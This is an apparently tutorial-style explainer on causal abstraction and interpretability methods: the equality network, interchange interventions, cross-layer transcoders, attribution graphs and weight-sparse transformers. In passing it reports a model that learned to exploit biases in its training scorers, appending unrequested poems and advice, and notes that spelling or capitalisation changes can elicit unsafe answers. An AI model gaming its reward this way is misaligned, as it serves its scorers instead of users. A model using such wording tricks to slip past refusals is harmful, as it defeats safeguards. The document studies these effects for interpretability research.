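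For a given label map and set of update rules, at most one higher-level rule G can satisfy the equation for the labels that states actually have. If such a rule exists and the network repeats the same update, applying G the same number of times to the starting state's label gives the label of the resulting state.

The lamp network's label "at least one switch is up" breaks the condition because it covers both (A, B) = (1, 0), which lights the lamp, and (2, 1), which does not.

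The condition depends only on which states share a label, not on what the labels mean. If we swapped the words "coffee" and "tennis" throughout an explanation, it would pass or fail as before. Useless labels can also pass. If every state has the label "the network is running", the higher-level rule is only that this label is always followed by itself. If every state has its own label, the higher-level rule just repeats the update rule. A good explanation needs labels between these extremes that still satisfy the condition.

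### Lumpability in Markov chains

Probability theory has an older version of the same idea. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with chances that depend only on its current state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when we can lump its states into groups and still have a Markov chain. Write p(n, m) for the chance of moving from state n to state m. The chain is lumpable if, for any two states n and n′ in the same group and for every group T,

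Σ p(n, m) = Σ p(n′, m), where both sums run over the states m in T.

For example, suppose the weather each day is dry, drizzle or downpour, and we want to lump the last two together as "wet". If the chance of a dry day tomorrow is 60% after either drizzle or a downpour, then it is 60% after a wet day, even if drizzle and downpours differ in how often they lead to each other.

If the chance of a dry day is 60% after drizzle but 20% after a downpour, the chain is not lumpable, because the chance of a dry day after a wet one depends on the mix of drizzle and downpours. It is 50% if three quarters of wet days are drizzle, but 30% if only a quarter are.

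In a neural network without randomness, every chance is 0 or 1. The two sums are then equal for every group only if n and n′ lead to states in the same group, which is the same-label condition.

### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to show how the equality algorithm can emerge from weights and ReLUs. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four nodes, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

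H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one node in each pair can be positive, so H₁ + H₂ is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call this a = |x₁ − x₂|, and let b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output node adds the first two, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

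Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The label maps set B1 to 1 ("the first pair matches") if H₁ = H₂, and B2 to 1 if H₃ = H₄. They set C to 1 ("yes") if Y is 0, and to 0 ("no") if Y is positive. The second hidden layer has no label.

When every input is 0 or 1, there are four cases:

| a | b | B1 | B2 | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
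| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two weights must be negative, although at least one copy of the paper shows them as +0.99. With positive weights, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give Y = 1.98 and the answer "no", but the answer should be "yes" because both pairs differ.

The labels for B1 and B2 satisfy the same-label condition on these inputs. The states (H₁, H₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) share the label "the first pair differs", and they have the same effect on the rest of the network because the next layer receives only H₁ + H₂. The resulting rule is that C is 1 when B1 and B2 are the same, as in the equality algorithm.

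### Why interventions demand more

So far we have let the network run undisturbed, but an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why that is not enough. They describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Two of its hidden nodes compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), a third computes x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their total. For the input (5, 3), the hidden nodes have the values 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

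They group the first two hidden nodes and label them with a single binary variable, "the first number is at least as large". The higher-level rule is to output x₁ if the variable is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. This rule is right for every input. But suppose we keep the input (5, 3) and set the two grouped nodes to 0 and 2, their values on the input (1, 3). The variable is now 0, so the rule predicts an output of 3. The network still outputs 5, because half of 0 + 2 + 8 is 5.

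The rule fails this test, although Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it as an exact abstraction of the network. The network adds the two grouped nodes together, so it never uses the information about which number is larger. A better label for the group is "the size of the difference". The rule then adds this size to the sum of the two numbers and halves the result, and it correctly predicts the effect of the swap.

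Causal abstraction builds interventions into the definition. Let 𝓛 be the network and 𝓗 the high-level model. For an intervention i on the network, let 𝓛ᵢ be the network with i in place, and let ω(i) be the matching intervention on 𝓗. Run gives the values of all the variables when a model runs. The models match exactly if

τ(Run(𝓛ᵢ)) = Run(𝓗_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a match. Interventions that only set the inputs give us the undisturbed case again.

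Researchers usually want constructive abstraction, a stricter relation in which each high-level variable is read from a separate group of nodes. They can leave out some nodes, such as those in the second hidden layer of the equality network.

In effect, the same-label condition now has to hold for every combination of values the groups can take, including combinations that never occur together in an ordinary run. The equality network meets this condition when its inputs are 0 or 1. For example, on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ and Y is 0. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are replaced with their values on (1, 1, 0, 0), which are both 0. Then a is 0 and b is still 1, so Y is 0.01 and the answer changes to "no". The algorithm predicts this change, because B1 has changed to 1 and B2 has not.

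Requiring separate groups rules out some descriptions that are correct in an ordinary run. In the earlier circuit where D1 compares the first pair and D2 computes the answer from all four inputs, we could label D1 as B1, and label the two nodes together as B2 according to whether D1 and D2 are equal. These labels are right on every input, and the equality rule gives the right C. But B2 also depends on D1, so changing D1 changes both variables. To set B1 to 1 without affecting B2, we would have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewrite D2's rule to compare only A3 and A4.

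Some interventions at one level have no match at the other. Setting H₁ but not H₂ doesn't fix whether the two are equal, so it only partly intervenes on B1. A high-level intervention can also lack a low-level match. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) ask what it would mean to change the temperature in the ideal gas law while keeping pressure and volume constant. They therefore give each model a list of allowed interventions.

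We also have to decide which states the label map covers. If someone set H₁ and H₂ both to 1, the formula for B1 would label them a match because they are equal. But the next layer would add them and behave as if the first two inputs differed by 2. With b = 1, the network would answer "yes" where the algorithm predicts "no". No input can produce this state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

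Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handle such cases by letting a label map leave some states unlabeled. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the map must still cover every value that some input produces in the nodes. A constructive abstraction must therefore predict the result of every interchange intervention, but it can ignore activations that no input produces.

Grouping is easy in hand-built networks. In trained networks, a variable is often spread across nodes that also carry other variables, so researchers may first need an alignment map to separate the variables.

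### When the labels mislead

The equality network takes any numbers as inputs, so suppose that each object's value can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. For the input (0.004, 0, 1, 0), a is 0.004 and b is 1. Both pairs differ, so the algorithm says "yes". But the network's output is

Y = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004 ≈ 0.002,

which means "no". The labels for B1 and B2 are correct here, since neither pair matches. The trouble is that (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0.004, 0, 1, 0) have the same labels and lead to different answers. There is no rule for C in terms of B1 and B2 on this wider range of inputs.

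We can find exactly where the algorithm goes wrong. Let s be the smaller of a and b, and l the larger. Then

|a − b| − 0.99(a + b) = (l − s) − 0.99(l + s) = 0.01l − 1.99s.

This is positive, and so gives "no", when s is less than l/199. That answer is right if s is 0, because one pair matches and the other differs, but wrong if s is greater than 0.

Changing the weight of 0.99 does not remove the problem. At 0.999, the network would fail only when the smaller difference is under 1/1999 of the larger, but the output that separates "no" from "yes" on binary inputs would shrink from 0.01 to 0.001. At 1, the total inside the ReLU would never be positive, so the network would classify every input as "yes".

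### Finer labels, narrower domains and probabilistic rules

If two states have the same label but different outcomes, a researcher can split the label. Here we could replace B1 and B2 with the sizes of the differences, a and b. The rule "answer yes if the smaller difference is at least 1/199 of the larger" is then exact for every input, if two zeros count as a "yes".

A simpler label, which counts two objects as the same when they are less than 0.01 apart, fails in some cases. It gives the right answer for a = 0.004 and b = 1, but the wrong one for a = 0.004 and b = 0, where the network outputs "no" although both pairs count as matches under this label.

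No coarser labels for the two separate pairs will work. For any two different positive values of a, we can choose a value of b between 1/199 of the smaller and 1/199 of the larger. With that b, the network answers "yes" for the smaller a and "no" for the larger, so any label that treated the two values of a alike would break the same-label condition. The only exact description of this kind keeps a and b in full, and it no longer describes a network that checks whether things are the same.

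Another repair keeps the labels and narrows the domain. If the inputs can take only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the smallest nonzero difference is 1/100 of the largest. The equality algorithm is then exact on all 101⁴ (about 104 million) inputs, and it also predicts the result of swapping activations between them. The researcher has to state this restriction as part of the claim, because the words "the first pair matches" don't suggest it.

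The third option is to accept that the labels determine the outcome only with some probability. As with the wet days, the probability depends on how often the different states behind a label occur. For inputs on which both pairs differ, the share answered "yes" could be almost anything:

| Inputs on which both pairs differ | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Values drawn at random between 0 and 1 | 99.3% |
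| Values in steps of 0.01 | 100% |
| First two values less than 0.005 apart, last two always 0 and 1 | 0% |

A rule such as "if both pairs differ, the network outputs yes 99.3% of the time" therefore describes the network on a particular set of inputs, and it may not hold on another set.

Interventions raise the same problem. If we want to make the first pair differ, we have to choose how much. Beckers and colleagues compare this to setting a room to 70°F, which we wouldn't normally consider doing by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even if the average came out right. They propose specifying an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level change that could carry out a given high-level change. In the equality network with b = 1, replacing H₁ and H₂ with their values on a random input gives the wrong answer about 1% of the time. If we took the values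 only from inputs whose first two objects are nearly identical, the network could give the wrong answer every time.

### Whether exact rules exist at the level of concepts

Researchers argued about this long before they could test it on large networks. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, discussed the approach in cognitive science that models thinking with networks of simple units. He proposed that the "intuitive processor," which handles skilled activities such as perception and fluent speech, has no "complete, formal, and precise" description at the level of concepts, and that such a description generally exists only at the level of units and their activations.

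He argues that because the update rules are simple, a network in which each unit stood for a concept and each connection for an association between concepts might explain how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Concepts must therefore correspond to complicated patterns over many units. For example, in a model that Rumelhart and McClelland built to form the past tense of English verbs, the word "go" was a large pattern of activity over units that stood for fine details of sound. Although the units interact in simple ways, the patterns interact in complicated ones, so an analyst has to calculate how one pattern affects another and can usually do so only approximately.

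In the terms used here, Smolensky expected labels drawn from ordinary concepts to generally violate the same-label condition. He allowed that conceptual rules might describe a system's competence, or what it would do under ideal conditions, while its actual performance departed from them. The equality network behaves this way when its inputs can take any value. It follows the rule on well-separated inputs but breaks it when one difference is much smaller than the other.

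But the same network also has an exact conceptual description when its inputs come in steps of 0.01. Complicated patterns can obey simple rules if the differences between them cancel out before they affect anything else. Smolensky's argument gives reason to expect approximate rules in many cases, but it does not show that exact rules are impossible in any particular case. He presented his view as a hypothesis and thought a substantial empirical assessment was probably at least a decade away.

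Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the symbolic view in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises their central argument. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts by combining symbols has this property, called systematicity, by construction. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that traditional neural networks lack it and are therefore not good models of the mind.

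A neural network could still be systematic by implementing a symbolic system, just as a computer's circuits implement a program. The program would give an exact and complete account at the level of concepts, and the network would only be the hardware. Smolensky accepted that someone could translate a symbolic program into a network, but he denied that the mind works this way. He wrote that it would be a real defeat for the research programme if connectionist models turned out to be mere implementations.

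Critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that specialised networks can be more systematic, and people less systematic, than the two had claimed. Griffiths and colleagues think language models have since strengthened the case for networks. These models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. But changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can still lead language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests, which we would not expect from a system that applied one rule to every wording.

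This evidence concerns behaviour, so it cannot show whether the networks contain states that obey symbolic rules. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that networks fall somewhere between simply implementing symbolic systems and being so different from them that we should stop talking about symbols. They propose using symbolic systems mainly at Marr's computational level, to describe the problems that minds and networks solve, and subsymbolic processes at the algorithmic level. If they are right, a symbolic rule could describe a network's task very well but describe its internal steps poorly.

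### Approximate abstraction

Modern work on causal abstraction treats the disagreement as a matter of degree. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) noted that mappings between levels are only approximately correct in most real settings. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly describes the practical aim of interpretability for large networks as approximate causal abstraction.

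Beckers and colleagues define approximate abstraction by comparing two ways of getting a high-level result from the same low-level input and intervention. One is to run the low-level system and translate its result into high-level terms. The other is to translate the input and intervention first, then run the high-level model. The error is the distance between the two results. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the error is at most α for every input and every allowed intervention. Exact abstraction is the case where α is 0.

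Their main example is a climate model by Chalupka and colleagues, which condenses detailed maps of Pacific wind and sea surface temperature into two variables with a few states each. One of the temperature states corresponded to El Niño, but the model's predictions about the effect of wind on temperature were only approximately right.

Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases, as when we apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. The worst-case error is therefore not always the most useful measure, so they also define measures based on the average error and on the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size.

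Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate average error with a model of addition that keeps only multiples of 10. Suppose we round every number down to a multiple of 10. The true sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds to 40, but the rounded numbers add up to 30. This happens whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The worst error is therefore 10, the average error is 4.5 and the probability of any error is 45%. We might use the average error if we are estimating the size of a crowd, and the probability of any error if we are checking an invoice.

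A small error at the low level can also become a much larger one at the high level. Beckers and colleagues prove that when we approximate a system and then abstract from it, we may have to multiply the error by a factor that depends on how sensitive the labels are. In the equality network with b = 1, changing a from 0.004 to 0.006 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". A copy of the activations accurate to within 0.002 could therefore get C completely wrong, so a small reconstruction error in an SAE does not guarantee a small error in the explanation built on it.

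Whether the equality algorithm counts as a good description of this network can depend on how we measure error. We count the error as 0 when the algorithm predicts C correctly and 1 when it doesn't. If the inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is 1. But if we intervene only on B1 and B2, using activations from random inputs, the average error is at most about 0.7%. With inputs in steps of 0.01, both the worst-case and average errors are 0.

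## Build and check a labelled circuit in a language model

The hand-built equality network has only nine computing nodes, so we can work out its higher-level rules on paper. For a large language model, researchers usually train a second network to imitate part of it, and look for labels and rules in the second network. They then have to check that the language model follows the same rules.

### How a transcoder works

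Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and give each token a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately, using nodes much like those in the lamp network. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

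An SAE describes the vector at one point in this process. To find how an SAE feature before an MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through the MLP's nodes, where it depends on everything else that is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) avoids this with a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of copying the input.

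Each feature has an encoder direction e, which it detects, and a decoder direction d (a column of the decoder matrix D), which it writes. One feature influences another in a later layer through a weight, the dot product of the first feature's d and the second feature's e. This weight stays the same across inputs, although the activations change. If the first feature writes (2, 1) and the second detects (1, −0.5), the weight is 1.5. When the first feature has an activation of 4, it therefore adds 6 to the total that enters the second feature's ReLU.

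Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. This cross-layer transcoder (CLT) predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ as

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) f(1) + D(2→ℓ) f(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) f(ℓ),

where f(k) lists the features that read from layer k. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, and a CLT can represent it once. When the prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

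### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Even so, an explanation of the replacement model may not explain the original.

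To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They add the CLT's error back into each layer as a fixed quantity, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

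Freezing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up the direct routes between them, including those through attention. The edges into a feature account for its total input before it applies its threshold.

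Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Suppose "Dallas" supplies half the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the answer "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 5% directly. The total influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the matrix M holds the scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

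M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Finally, the researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all three helped produce the D in the acronym "NDAG". A supernode is safe to treat as one variable if it meets the same-label condition, so that it doesn't matter which of its features are active. Ameisen and colleagues generally look for features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, which is a weaker requirement.

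### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then produced its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

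The graph contained these labelled steps:

"Dallas" → "Texas"

"capital" → "say a capital"

"Texas" and "say a capital" → "say Austin" → the output "Austin"

Labels that begin with "say" are output-side labels. The label "Texas" is simplified, because one feature in that group responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the feature's connection with the state matters here.

After fixing the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues checked these steps in the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than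 a capital.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this, so the result is good evidence that a representation of the state helps determine the answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activation. The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

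Other experiments measured how much interventions changed the output. One model had learned to exploit, in its answers, known biases in the systems used to score its training. After writing a requested poem, it sometimes added another poem about the task. Inhibiting features related to the biases reduced the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the same model told the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of 50 sampled answers and told the user to vote in 56%. Inhibition reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

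Some successful interventions don't independently support a graph. The method holds MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so a feature's direct effects within that range follow from the same arithmetic that produced the edges. Effects in later layers and on the final output are better tests of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several stopping layers and report the one with the largest effect. Inhibition may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach, because no ordinary prompt gives a feature a negative activation.

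### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues could check labels more thoroughly in arithmetic because they could run every addition problem with numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. The last-digit paths included features for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which led to features for "the sum ends in 5". Combining this last digit with the approximate size gave 95.

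The update rules explain why the model needs the intermediate features. Before its threshold, a feature's total input is one amount that depends on the first number, plus another that depends on the second, plus a constant. Call this total P(m, n). Then

P(1, 4) + P(2, 3) = P(1, 3) + P(2, 4),

because both sides add up the same contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one on the right must too. No feature that reads the two numbers directly can be active for every pair that sums to 5 and for no others. We can therefore reject the label "the sum is 5" for such a feature without running the model.

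When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model output 98. Its tens digit is right, and it ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The description correctly separates the two paths but doesn't reliably predict which wrong digit will appear.

The complete set of problems also exposed mistakes in labelling. The researchers had relied on examples in ordinary text and mislabelled a feature for "6 + 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They point out that such distinctions must be much harder to draw among features related to refusing requests, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

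### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs or labels. The largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On some prompts, the errors leave the model's behaviour unexplained. When someone asked for malware in words with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words.

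Pruning the graph removes more. For one acronym prompt, the default graph had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from interpretable nodes that the graph keeps. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 but was much harder to read.

Freezing attention can leave out the most interesting step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to write "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without showing how the model had selected 1945. The perturbation experiments also kept attention fixed, so they couldn't reveal these effects. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse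 transformers have interpretable circuits* that later work by Kamath and others makes progress on explaining attention patterns but does not usually yield simple circuits.

A graph normally shows only active features, but inactive features can also matter. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about a familiar person, a researcher may need to add the suppressed "can't answer" features to the graph.

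The graph's rules are also only approximate, and long stretches of the graph are less reliable than short ones. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same small changes in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged further over later layers. The Dallas explanation spans many layers, so the California swap is better evidence for it than the method's general accuracy.

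Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases that show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Other researchers can now use the method on models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for producing the graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides another library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

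### True labels with the wrong rules

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error may work differently from the layer it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that gives the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

When Olah trained a transcoder on varied random inputs, it recovered these ReLU features almost exactly. He then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature,

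ReLU(λ p · x − b),

which responds to p and writes a copy of p to the output.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's activation on the input p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly writes 1 in each of the first three places. The sparsity penalty favours the transcoder's method because it uses one active feature where the network's own method needs three.

The label "the input is p" correctly describes when this feature is active in the training data, but the network doesn't compute whether its input is p. If we change the first entry from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The transcoder's feature falls to 0.9, and if its other features stay off, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). An explanation based on the transcoder would wrongly imply that each output depends on all three inputs.

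Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two matrices are

| Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

The reconstruction error at p is 0, but six entries of the matrices differ by 1, so the sum of squared differences is 6. Jacobian matching adds this sum to the quantity that training minimises. Calculating whole matrices would take too much computation for a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

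In the toy model, this removed the false feature, although some other features were still slightly rotated. A transcoder might avoid the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. In a network with superposition, a perfect match may not be desirable, because the Jacobian also reflects interference between features. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in its claims.

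### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

An ordinary transcoder has limited room for this error because it has to match the network after every layer. A CLT has more freedom because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a CLT can represent a process with several steps as a set of one-step shortcuts.

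Its example is close to the equality task. The network receives two pairs of values, each 1 or −1, and should answer "yes" only if both pairs differ. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and the second computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If a pair differs, one of its two nodes is 1, so the second layer gives 1 only when both pairs differ.

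According to the longer online version, a CLT trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four recognised the four inputs for which the answer is "yes", and the other four detected matching pairs. In the network itself, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps.

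The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's outputs to all layers, joined into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds about √2, or 1.41, to the penalty, while two features that each write such a vector to one layer add about 2 in total.

One commenter argued that the example would be more convincing if the CLT gave wrong answers on new inputs, because unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions. That standard may be enough if we only want to predict answers, but the lookup table gives the wrong result if we intervene on the comparison.

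The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separately decoded transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods led to different explanations of how the model completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders found features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new passages with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Weakening them made the model write "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggested simple memorisation. They acknowledge that the CLT could still be right about this passage, since nobody knows the true circuit.

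The bias tends to hide intermediate steps, so it gives us little reason to doubt the "Texas" step in the Dallas example. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more open to question, because a CLT might draw such an edge even if the model used an intermediate step. The researchers suggest separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer. They had not tested this, and a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

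### Networks trained with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI don't need an imitation, because they train a language model whose own weights are easier to read. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each node has only a few connections.

They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary (dense) models with similar overall performance.

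One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one node detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark. The labels here apply to the model's own nodes, and the rules are its own weights.

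A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues label one of its quantities "list depth", but the circuit calculates it by averaging an open-bracket detector over all the preceding tokens. One open bracket in five tokens gives the same average as two in ten. A more accurate label would be "the share of tokens that are open brackets". The researchers used the averaging to predict that the model would close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the sparse model to use too many brackets by putting an unmatched one in a comment before the list.

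These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the small size of the circuit. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results on language tasks but presented four lines of evidence that the pruning method can produce unfaithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect test, and some of their circuits still contain nodes with several roles. Reading the weights directly may avoid some of the problems with pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

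Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it easier to interpret but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

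They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents some of the same quantities as the sparse one, but they do not show that it computes them with the same circuit.

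## Test the description by intervening on the network

In the Dallas example, researchers replaced one step of the description with California and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. An interchange intervention is the same kind of test, but the replacement activations come from running the network on another input. Researchers can therefore repeat it on thousands of pairs of inputs without deciding how strongly to steer.

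Suppose we want to know whether a pattern in a trained network plays the role of B1 in the equality algorithm. We choose a base input and a source input, and then:

1. Run the network on the source and record the pattern.
2. Run the network on the base, replace the pattern with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue.
3. Run the algorithm on the base with B1 held at its value on the source.
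4. Compare the two answers.

Let the base be triangle, triangle, square, pentagon, and the source square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The answer to both is "no", because only one pair matches in each. If we hold B1 at 0 on the base, neither pair counts as a match, so the algorithm answers "yes". A network that also switches to "yes" can't have copied its answer from the source.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. For one variable and n inputs,

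IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)].

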